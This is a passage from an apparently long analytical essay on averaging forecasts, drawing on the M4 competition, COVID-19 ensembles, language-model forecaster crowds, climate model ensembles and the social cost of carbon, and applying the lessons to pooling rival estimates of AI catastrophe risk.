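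Qian and colleagues also dispute that the simple average is robust. Researchers often screen out poor forecasts before averaging, which makes the simple average look good, and they tend not to emphasise it when it does badly. Adding one poor or redundant forecast can substantially change the result. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, equal weights predicted worse than most of the alternatives, both in simulations and on real weather data.

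### Forecasting competitions and COVID-19

The M4 competition of 2018 tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 50 of the 248 participants submitted forecasts for every series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. Simple combinations also did well. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts.

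The top two entries were more elaborate. The winner mixed statistics with machine learning and was close to 10% more accurate than the organisers' benchmark combination. The runner-up combined eight methods, using weights learned by a machine-learning algorithm. The competition's 100,000 series provided far more data for learning weights than most forecasters have.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested averaging during the pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set it up to collect and combine forecasts every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The models predicted weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead in 55 locations, including every state and the country as a whole. The score rewarded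 narrow ranges that contained the actual number of deaths.

The combined forecast, or ensemble, had 39% less error than a baseline that centred its forecast on the latest weekly figure. The two best individual models had 37% and 36% less. The ensemble produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. This reliability was its main benefit to a health official, who couldn't have known which individual model to trust because their rankings varied widely between weeks and places.

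The ensemble did worst when trends changed. The models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling, and averaging couldn't remove an error they shared. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious failure in forecasts of cases. Ensembles again did best overall, but in November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% ranges for states and territories contained the actual number less than half the time, even one week ahead. After similar failures in later waves, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. An AI catastrophe would be a much sharper break with the past than a new wave of a known disease.

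The Hub also shows how an average can mix answers to different questions. The organisers asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most models assumed a particular course of events, explicitly or implicitly, and seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change. This may not matter much over a few weeks, but a forecast of AI risk over several decades could depend heavily on whether the forecaster expects a moratorium, and an average would not show which forecasters expected one.

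### Averaging forecasts from language models

Researchers can assemble a crowd of forecasters cheaply by asking several language models the same question. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The experiment covered only 31 questions, too few to rule out a modest difference.

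In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether weaker models could together match a stronger one. They compared 70 forecasters, each a language model with a particular prompt and set of information, in 16 groups, some of which overlapped. The forecasters in each group shared more than 1,000 questions. In 11 groups, a weighted average of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest. In all 16, such a pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score. The weights were learned from separate training questions, and the results depended on learning them. Adding more models did not consistently help.

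Aitchison and colleagues found that the independence of models' errors can matter more than their individual skill. They tested five models on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and tried every permitted way of dividing a team's five forecasts among them. The best team took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their predictions were so similar that other models could replace them. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they consider the ranking more reliable than the exact figures.

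More capable language models may not give more independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. If someone asked a hundred language models about AI risk, their agreement could reflect shared errors.

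### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some scored forecasts come from people who also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, all either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results.

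Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance. This is strong evidence for combining forecasts, since the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. But the median did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and the evidence that it beat one that assumed no change was weak. The choice of questions favored the algorithms, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

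Both groups underestimated AI progress. The tournament included three AI benchmarks, covering mathematics problems, exam questions and reading comprehension, and a question about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
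| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Weighting the groups equally would have given an average of about 17%, more accurate than the superforecasters' forecast but less accurate than the experts'. The groups also erred in the same direction on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. In these cases, no average of the two groups' forecasts could have been more accurate than the better group's forecast.

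AI questions aren't always this hard for crowds. An older analysis by Metaculus found that its combined forecasts on AI questions robustly outperformed naive baselines. The tournament suggests only that people can share a mistaken view of how fast AI is advancing even when they disagree about its dangers.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's results therefore give no reason to put more weight on one side's long-run estimates, but they don't show that both sides are equally credible. Only 38 questions had resolved, few of them about AI, and predicting a benchmark result in 2024 may require different knowledge from predicting whether people can control much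 more capable systems. More questions will resolve in 2030.

### Can the record extend to long-run AI risk?

In the successes above, forecasters answered many similar questions, their errors were at least partly independent, and somebody recorded the outcomes. Forecasts of long-run AI risk meet these conditions poorly, and each unmet condition weakens the case for averaging in a different way.

The COVID-19 ensemble was rarely the best forecast for a given week and place, but its reliability was valuable because an official who used it hundreds of times avoided the worst mistakes. A government, however, might decide on an AI moratorium only once. Even then, the identity above shows that a government with no idea which forecaster is right will get a better expected Brier score from the average than from picking a forecaster at random. But that score measures only the accuracy of the risk estimate,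 and the government also needs to know what the moratorium would do.

Without outcomes, nobody can estimate weights or discover a shared bias. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The tournament's near-zero correlations give little reason to think that accuracy on short-run questions can substitute for that feedback.

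Independence is harder to judge because people who forecast AI risk often read the same research and discuss it with each other. The tournament showed that experts and superforecasters can be wrong in the same direction. Averaging reduces error most when forecasts are scattered around the true value. Models A and B disagree sharply, but if one of them is right, its error is zero and can't offset the other's large error.

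In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) offer a way to choose an averaging method when forecasters can't check the outcome. They compare the linear pool, which averages probabilities, with averaging quantiles such as medians. Suppose two models give normal distributions for the number of cases of a disease, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. Averaging quantiles gives a single peak at 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging probabilities keeps both peaks and gives a standard deviation of about 12.7.

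Howerton and colleagues simulated a year-long outbreak among 1,000 people. Two models assumed that immunity lasts, and two assumed that it wears off. The total number of cases was usually either 500 to 1,000, if the outbreak ended after one wave, or 1,500 to 2,000, if the disease kept circulating. Averaging probabilities preserved both possibilities. Averaging quantiles moved the higher peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, between the two likely ranges, and predicted worse than averaging probabilities in 84% of the simulations.

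The result changed for the largest number of cases in a single week, which depended mainly on how easily the disease spread and hardly at all on whether immunity lasted. For this measure, averaging quantiles did better 54% of the time, and 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the mean of the models' rates. Howerton and colleagues conclude that forecasters should average quantiles when differences between models resemble random error, and average probabilities when the differences represent real alternatives. In their simulations, the truth always lay within the range the models covered, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

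The same distinction applies to the moratorium. Averaging the quantiles of the two models' predicted effects gives a confident forecast of no effect, while averaging the probabilities keeps the even chance of a 20-point fall or a 20-point rise.

The forecasting record gives better support for averaging the inputs to such models. For example, forecasters could predict each year how far the less careful developers will be behind the leading companies a year later, and those predictions could be checked. Their average might well be more accurate than either side's own estimate, and both Model A and Model B could use it. It would not show whether the leading companies can control the systems they build.

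## What climate science learned from averaging its models

Climate scientists can check their models against today's climate and the recent past, but they can't yet check projections for 2100. They have averaged models anyway for more than twenty years and argued about it for much of that time. Their experience shows what can go wrong when people take an average that does well on questions they can check and use it to answer one they can't.

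### What a climate ensemble is

A climate model divides the atmosphere, ocean and land into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move through it. The large-scale motion follows established physics, such as the conservation of mass and energy. Clouds and turbulence are too small for the grid, so modellers approximate their effects with simplified formulas, which vary between teams. A multi-model ensemble is a set of such models run under the same conditions, and the multi-model mean is the average of their outputs.

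Most ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which runs in numbered rounds. CMIP3 supplied the projections for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and CMIP6 supplied them for the 2021 report. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla et al., 2026) reviews the use of these ensembles and is meant to help researchers prepare for the seventh round. The project's network now includes more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes.

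A climate projection is a conditional forecast. It predicts what the climate will do if greenhouse gas emissions follow a given path, called a scenario. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) explain in *Storylines* that climate scientists do not assign probabilities to these scenarios because they depend on what people do. Climate scientists therefore report a separate result for each scenario. The moratorium table likewise gave each policy its own column, but averaging within each column still hid the policy's effect.

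Nobody designed these ensembles to cover the range of possible models. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) describes CMIP3 as a collection of best guesses from whichever centres had the interest and resources to contribute. Such a collection can distort even simple comparisons. Uncertainty should grow with warming, but in CMIP3 the range of projected warming for 2100 looked wider under two lower-emission scenarios than under a high-emission one, because fewer models had run the high-emission scenario. When Knutti and colleagues kept only the models that had run all the scenarios, the ranges for the lower ones shrank considerably.

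### Why the mean matches today's climate

Over several generations of climate models, the multi-model mean has matched observations of today's climate better than any single model on most variables. This is partly because errors cancel, as they do in forecasting tournaments. It is also because a model that simulates temperature well may be mediocre on rainfall or winds, while the mean does well on almost everything.

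*On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) constructs an artificial example of cancellation. One model gets temperatures exactly right in the Eastern Hemisphere and has random errors in the Western. The other has the same errors in the Eastern and is exactly right in the Western. An equal-weight average has half the mean squared error of either model, but it is slightly wrong everywhere. Someone who knew where each model was reliable could take one hemisphere from each and have no error.

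Real models also share errors, which averaging can't remove. Knutti and colleagues compared 22 models' temperatures for 1980–1999 with observations and measured how the typical error fell as they averaged more models. Most of the improvement came from the first five models, and there was little after ten. If the errors had been independent, the typical error would have kept falling towards zero. Even an infinite number of models of the same quality would have left about half the error, which by the earlier formula for correlated forecasts implies an average correlation of about 0.25. An average of the few best models was more accurate than the average of all of them.

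Some of these shared errors have lasted for decades. Satellites show one main band of heavy rain over the eastern Pacific, just north of the equator. Katzenberger and colleagues report that CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 models commonly produce a second one south of the equator. Averaging all three generations of models would not remove the second band.

Knutti and colleagues found little sign that models which simulate today's climate well also agree about the future, so the mean's success on today's climate gives less reason to trust its projections. In most places on land, a model's accuracy on current temperature explained less than 20% of the differences in projected warming, and many of the correlations looked like chance. Knutti and colleagues also ranked 22 models by how well they matched 37 observed quantities. The projected rainfall trends of the best 11 were hardly closer together than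 those of 11 models picked at random.

### Rainfall changes that average away

Models generally agree that high latitudes will get wetter and the subtropics drier as the world warms. They often disagree about exactly where the biggest changes will occur, and in some regions about whether rainfall will rise or fall.

Suppose one model predicts that the north of a country will lose 20% of its rain and the south none, while another predicts the reverse. Averaging them gives a 10% loss everywhere. If crops fail when rainfall drops by more than 15%, they fail on half the country's farmland under either model, but on none of it under the average. If the models are equally likely, 10% is the correct expected loss for each half of the country. The mistake is to calculate the harvest as if that expected loss were what will actually happen.

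Knutti and colleagues found this effect in CMIP3. They calculated the trend in rainfall from 1900 to 2100, per degree of global warming, on land between 60°S and 60°N. In almost every model, some places dried by more than 15% per degree over the year, and by more than 20% per degree in their dry season. The multi-model mean didn't show drying that severe anywhere. The pooled distribution of changes from the individual models was about 50% wider than the distribution from the mean map. They conclude that if one of the models is right and we don't know which, we should expect rainfall changes about 50% larger than those in the mean.

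The average can also describe a climate that no model could produce. If two variables follow a curve in every model, their averages generally won't lie on that curve, just as the experts' average GDP did not equal the product of their other averages. Knutti and colleagues add that when a system could settle into either of two states, the average may describe a state between them that does not exist.

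*Analyzing precipitation projections* (2011) tested whether the mean's advantage depends on how it is scored. The study ranked the CMIP3 models and their mean by errors across many climate variables, by errors in the global rainfall map, and by how well they reproduced particular regional rainfall features in areas where large changes are expected. The mean beat every model on the two global rankings but was only average on the regional features. A model can get a good global score by having small errors in many places. But averaging tends to blur the location and strength of rain belts, which might matter more to someone designing a reservoir.

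### Disagreement that is partly noise

Some of the apparent disagreement between models about rainfall comes from natural variability. If warming had no effect on rainfall in a region, each model would still show a small change between two periods, and about half the changes would be positive. A map of how many models agree on the direction of change would show no consensus, even though every model implies that warming has no effect there.

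Power, Delage and colleagues, in *Consensus on Twenty-First-Century Rainfall Projections*, looked for such regions in 24 CMIP3 models. They called a change small if it was less than a fifth of the usual year-to-year variation, or less than a tenth of average rainfall. On about 40% of the globe, fewer than 68% of the models agreed on the direction of change, the level that would be statistically significant if the models were independent. But on 11% to 13% of the globe, depending on the season, there was almost no agreement on direction and the change was very likely to be small. So in at least a quarter of the area that looked uncertain, the models agreed that rainfall would change little.

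*Analyzing precipitation projections* found that different runs of the same model, started from slightly different conditions, agreed about rainfall trends almost as poorly as different models did. Part of the disagreement between models therefore comes from weak trends and strong natural variability, rather than from differences in how the models represent physics.

These findings reduce the problem but don't remove it. Power and colleagues still found regions where some models project substantial increases and others substantial decreases, often between areas that the models agree will get wetter and areas they agree will get drier. The multi-model mean is close to zero in these regions, but it is also close to zero where all the models project little change. Farmers can plan for roughly today's rainfall if all the models project little change, but not if half project drought and half project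 floods, and they would need to see the separate models to know which case applies. An average of zero for the moratorium's effect is ambiguous in the same way.

### Shared code

Modelling centres borrow from each other, so 24 models do not give 24 independent results. Katzenberger and colleagues note that several American models, along with Canadian, British and Norwegian ones, use the same method to calculate how radiation passes through clouds. The British and Norwegian models also share an ocean component. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma and colleagues (2022) traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and used the family tree to weight them.

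Power and colleagues cite two studies that put the effective number of independent CMIP3 models at about 10 and at between 7.5 and 10. With 24 independent models, 68% agreement on the direction of a change is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 10, agreement must reach 80% to be equally convincing.

However, both studies measured similarity in how models simulate the past. Power and colleagues found that related models were 44% closer to each other than models in the ensemble as a whole in their simulations of natural rainfall variability, but only 17% closer in their projected rainfall changes. An adjustment based on today's climate could therefore overcorrect. There is also no agreed definition of independence. Two teams might write separate code based on the same mistaken idea. Teams might also reach similar results while representing the underlying processes differently, and Grusdt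 and colleagues suggest that their models should perhaps still count as independent.

### Hot models and the end of "model democracy"

Climate scientists call giving every model equal weight "model democracy". Its flaws mattered little for global temperature until the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), because the average happened to give a reasonable answer. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt reports in *#NotAllModels* (2021) that equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, ranged from 2.1°C to 4.6°C in the previous round, CMIP5. That was close to the 2°C to 4.5°C that other evidence then supported.

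CMIP6 ended this coincidence. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), written by the scientists behind a comment in *Nature*, reports that 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% exceeded the most sensitive CMIP5 model. A large review led by Steven Sherwood had used historical temperatures, evidence from ancient climates and studies of physical processes to narrow the likely range to between 2.6°C and 4.1°C. Many of the hot models reproduced past warming poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too.

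Schmidt points out that most of the eight hottest models, those above 5°C, came from highly respected groups whose models match today's average climate very well. This fits Knutti and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's skill at simulating the present climate is weak evidence about its projections of the future.

For its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021, the IPCC stopped using the raw mean for global temperature. It averaged the results of three published studies that had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit observed warming. It then combined this average with an emulator, a simple, fast climate model tuned to the assessed range of climate sensitivity. The resulting projections had 0.2°C to 0.7°C less warming in 2100 than the raw mean, depending on the scenario. Measured from 2015–2020, that is 15% to 29% less warming.

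The IPCC therefore still averaged several estimates of the same quantity, but only after testing each against evidence. In the raw mean, the weight given to high sensitivity had depended on the number of hot models, and so on which centres had submitted models. Schmidt thought discussing the CMIP6 mean was pointless for this reason, particularly because centres were still adding models.

The new method covers only global temperature and sea level. Researchers who study regional droughts or heatwaves still need the full models, and many kept using the raw average. The *Nature* comment *Climate simulations* (2022) urged them to follow the IPCC's lead. It suggests keeping only models whose transient climate response, a measure of warming while carbon dioxide is still rising, is between 1.4°C and 2.2°C. This reproduces the IPCC's temperature projections but discards 40% of the models.

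Discarding a model because it warms too fast also discards whatever it gets right. Projections of drought in the North American southwest, for example, are highly uncertain but have little to do with a model's sensitivity. A Carbon Brief article therefore recommends comparing models at the same level of warming, where possible, instead of in the same year. A hot model might reach 2°C of warming in 2040 and a cooler one in 2060, but both can show what happens to rainfall in a world 2°C warmer. This separates the question of how quickly the world will warm from the question of what warming will do. The method is imperfect because the speed of warming and the pattern of air pollution also affect the result, and policymakers still need to know when each level will arrive.

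Hot models are also useful as warnings. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that they remain valuable for exploring what would happen if sensitivity turned out to be very high. Carbon Brief agrees that they suit the study of unlikely but severe outcomes, and still puts the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%. It makes sense to report the likely warming and the worst case separately, because including hot models in an average exaggerates the likely warming and excluding them leaves out the worst case.

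### The dispute over weights

An alternative to giving every model an equal vote is to weight them. In 2017, Knutti and colleagues proposed a scheme that reduces the weight of models that simulate the real world poorly or duplicate others. They applied it to Arctic sea ice, and tested it by treating each model in turn as the real world and checking how well the rest predicted it. In *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, Collins welcomed the scheme as a step forward but thought sea ice was a favourable case, because known errors in the models are strongly related to the projections. Nobody had found such a simple relationship for average rainfall.

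The same concern applies to the IPCC's adjustment. *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill of Climate Model Ensembles?* examines whether weighting models by their record on global temperature also improves predictions of other variables, such as rainfall, and its abstract begins with the answer "It depends."

Grusdt and colleagues distinguish two ways to choose weights. The first scores each model separately, as Bayesian model averaging does. The second scores the weighted average, as stacking does. (Some climate scientists use the name Bayesian model averaging for the second method.) To test how each method handles duplicates, they combined one model with up to ten copies of another, equally accurate model. When models were scored separately, the first model's weight fell from a half with one copy to one eleventh with ten. When the weighted average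 was scored, it stayed at a half, just as duplicates made no difference to stacking.

Joint scoring can make projections look more certain than they are. Any weighted average of models lies between the extremes, so a collection of such averages covers a narrower range than the models. Grusdt and colleagues applied the method to 38 CMIP6 models. Before they used any evidence, the 90% range of the original models was about 1.36 times as wide as the range of the weighted averages. A reader who saw only the final, narrower range might have attributed the whole reduction to the data.

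They then weighted the models by climate sensitivity, using the range from the Sherwood review, which lowered the projected warming. The weighted and unweighted averages matched temperatures from 1950 to 2014 almost equally well. This neither confirms nor refutes the weights, because sensitivity has had little influence on warming so far and matters much more later in the century. The best evidence for distinguishing between the models may therefore come from sources other than recent temperatures.

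The debate over weighting is still open in 2026. Grusdt and colleagues describe it as widely accepted that weights should reflect both performance and independence. Katzenberger and colleagues see value in weighting, but warn that a scheme can give models more weight for agreeing with the majority and too little to an informative outlier. They also report that most studies of climate impacts still use simple means. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) extends weighting to the economic scenarios used as inputs to climate models, which are just as much a product of chance and convenience. Knutti and colleagues warned in 2009 that overconfidence from bad weights may do more harm than the information lost by weighting models equally or not combining them, and that still seems right.

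### Storylines

Shepherd and colleagues propose using storylines when the mean hides the differences between possible futures. They define a storyline as a physically consistent account of how past events unfolded or how plausible future events could unfold. Researchers study what drives each storyline and whether those drivers are plausible, but don't assign it a probability.

The approach grew partly from the fact that scientists understand some effects of warming better than others. Warmer air holds more moisture, and theory, observations and models agree on this kind of effect. Changes in winds and storm tracks are much less certain and vary between models. Averaging the models combines both kinds of effect and can give what Shepherd and colleagues call a "washed-out" response that no model produces.

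Climate models' projections of future winds over the northern mid-latitudes differ largely because the models differ in how much the tropics warm, how much the Arctic warms, and how the winds high above the pole change. Zappa and Shepherd used these three factors to build several storylines of European winter climate for a given level of global warming. For storms in central Europe and winter drying around the Mediterranean, the most extreme storylines differed by as much as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

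This approach identifies the variables that explain why the models' results differ, so each storyline has a cause that scientists can study and observers can watch for. It is close to model expansion, except that nobody puts weights on the new variables. AI risk might similarly have two storylines, one for each value of the "source of danger" variable.

Storylines also make it easier to consider events that depend on each other. For a study of the Upper Colorado River Basin's water supply, researchers and water managers jointly developed a "hotter and drier" storyline. They included its effects on snow, insect damage and wildfire, because these would change how water runs off the land. Averaging each factor separately across models would have produced a combination that might never occur.

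Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that critics can call storylines anecdotes. A vivid story may also seem more likely than it is. Knutti and colleagues warn that a few illustrative models may leave out the extremes, and that readers may assume the cases are equally likely even when nobody has said so. Their second point is close to Donnelly's objection to listing models without saying how plausible each one is. Even so, storylines are now in regular use. *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues, 2024) reviews the ways researchers build them.

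### The social cost of carbon

Economists faced a similar choice when they estimated the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used this estimate to decide whether rules, such as those on fuel economy, are worth their cost.

In 2010, a working group of US government agencies ran three economic models, called DICE, PAGE and FUND, under five scenarios of economic growth and emissions. It then averaged the results, giving the models and scenarios equal weight. With future harms discounted at 3% a year, the average estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010 was about $21. The average was about $28 for DICE, $30 for PAGE and $6 for FUND.

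The models differed in structure. In FUND, a little warming was good for the world economy, partly because crops grow better with more carbon dioxide and people spend less on heating. In DICE, damage rose roughly with the square of the temperature increase. PAGE included a chance of sudden, very large losses once warming passed a threshold. Each model also had its own simplified climate, although the working group gave all three the same range of climate sensitivity. Nobody could tell from the $21 average how much of the gap between $6 and $30 came from climate science and how much from economics, or which research would narrow it.

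In 2017, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised the government to replace the three models with one framework made of four modules. The first would project population, economic growth and emissions, the second would estimate the resulting warming, the third would estimate the damage from that warming, and the fourth would discount future damage. Specialists in each field could build and update their own module, and a reader could see which assumption caused a change in the result.

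Rennert and colleagues published a model of this type, called GIVE, in *Nature* in 2022. It estimated the cost at $185 a ton, with a 90% range from $44 to $413, when the government's figure was $51. Deaths from heat accounted for $90 of the $185 and agriculture for $84, with energy use and rising seas making up the rest. Because the model was modular, it was also possible to see how much the estimate depended on the discount rate. Raising the rate from 2% to 3% reduced the estimate from $185 to $80. More than half of the increase over $51 therefore came from valuing the future more highly, and the rest from the new science and economics.

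The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the modular framework in 2023 and arrived at $190 a ton for emissions in 2020, using a discount rate of 2%. It still averaged, but only across three versions of the damage module. One came from GIVE, one from the Climate Impact Lab, a research group, and one from a statistical summary of earlier studies. They gave about $190, $190 and $200, respectively.

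| | 2010 estimate | 2023 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agencies averaged | Three complete models | Three damage modules in one framework |
| Central discount rate | 3% | 2% |
| Separate results per ton | $6, $28 and $30 | $190, $190 and $200 |
| Average per ton | $21 | $190 |

The 2023 average hides much less than the 2010 one, since its components nearly agree and anyone can see where they differ. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three versions share the same emissions, climate and discounting modules, and an error in any of these would shift all three. The versions also count different harms. For example, the Climate Impact Lab's includes lost working hours, and GIVE's does not. Similar totals therefore don't mean that the versions agree about who will be harmed or how.

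The EPA reported $120 a ton at a 2.5% discount rate and $340 at 1.5% alongside the $190, rather than averaging across the rates. The choice of rate is partly an ethical judgment about how much to value future people's losses, and an average would have hidden that judgment inside a technical result.

The government has since dropped its official estimate for political reasons. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates by executive order. That May, the White House budget office told agencies to leave the cost of greenhouse gas emissions out of their analyses unless the law plainly required it. Neither decision was based on a finding that the modular method was worse than the average it had replaced.

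### How far the comparison with AI risk goes

Published accounts of AI risk are also an ensemble of opportunity, because they come from whoever was interested in writing one. Counting them is therefore a poor way to set weights, as the duplicate versions of Model A showed. The hot models caused a milder version of this problem in climate science, which has far better data.

The moratorium dispute resembles rainfall projections more closely than global temperature projections. Every climate model projects warming when carbon dioxide rises, so an average of their temperatures is at worst too high or too low. But climate models differ on whether warming will bring more or less rain to some regions, just as Models A and B differ on whether a moratorium raises or lowers the risk.

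The comparison between climate models and AI risk forecasts fails because of the evidence available to test them. Climate models share physical laws that nobody in the field disputes. Researchers can run the models as often as computing resources allow and test them against satellites, weather stations and the traces of past ice ages. *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, 2026) reviews a decade of methods for doing so. The IPCC could give less weight to the hot models because it had independent evidence about climate sensitivity. No comparable evidence exists about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Excluding a forecast of 60% because most others were below 20% would screen it against opinion, and would remove a correct outlier as readily as a mistaken one.

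The modular approach may transfer to AI risk better than the weights. People who disagree about that risk could share modules for the inputs that forecasters can check, such as how far behind the less careful developers are. But the economists could build their framework because DICE, PAGE and FUND all followed the same chain, from emissions to warming to damage. Models A and B would first need a common chain. In A, a moratorium reduces the risk by giving researchers time, while in B it increases it by changing who leads. A shared framework would need both paths and a way to estimate how strong each one is.

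## What surveys reveal about rival views of AI risk

To build a shared model of AI risk, people would need to know where their reasoning differs. A survey that collects one probability from each person can't show this. A few recent projects also asked for reasons, or for separate forecasts of different futures.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most detailed survey project, which also led to an article in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The project followed up the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants had disagreed widely about AI and hardly persuaded each other.

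In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 "sceptics", who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

The project was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

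Sceptics and a concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited growing attention to AI from governments and the public rather than anything the sceptics had argued.

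Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments. It isn't unusual for people to keep their views after such exchanges. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

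Discussion did fill some gaps in participants' models. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which they had hardly considered before. Friedenberg and Halpern would call this a difference in focus rather than a contradiction. Another participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", so a lower forecast of catastrophe didn't necessarily mean less worry.

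### Pooling the two groups

The arithmetic mean of the final medians is about 10%. The corresponding odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, and their geometric mean is 0.0173, which gives a probability of 1.7%. The groups also answered broader questions, and we can pool those medians in the same way:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
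| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 35% | 34.8% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 89% | 89% |

In the bottom two rows, the groups nearly agree, so the choice of average hardly matters. In the top row, the two averages, 1.7% and 10%, differ by a factor of six, and neither is near either group's median. The 1.7% is near the top of the sceptics' final range (0.0001% to 2%), while the 10% is within the concerned group's range (2.4% to 55%). The choice of average in that row therefore determines which group's range contains the result.

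Taking the median of all 22 participants doesn't avoid the problem. The median is 2.2%, which depends entirely on two people, the highest sceptic at 2% and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4%. One more sceptic would have made it 2%, and one more concerned participant 2.4%.

Equal weights reflect the researchers' decision to recruit 11 people for each side, so they aren't neutral. If the sceptics had twice as much weight as the other side, the arithmetic mean of the medians would be 6.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well on the near-term questions, so past accuracy doesn't supply better weights.

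Pooling might still do little harm if both sides want the same response. One sceptic considered even a 1% risk high. Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A policymaker who only needs to know whether the risk is high enough to justify safety research could use almost any of these averages. But someone choosing between policies would also need to know what each side thinks causes the danger.

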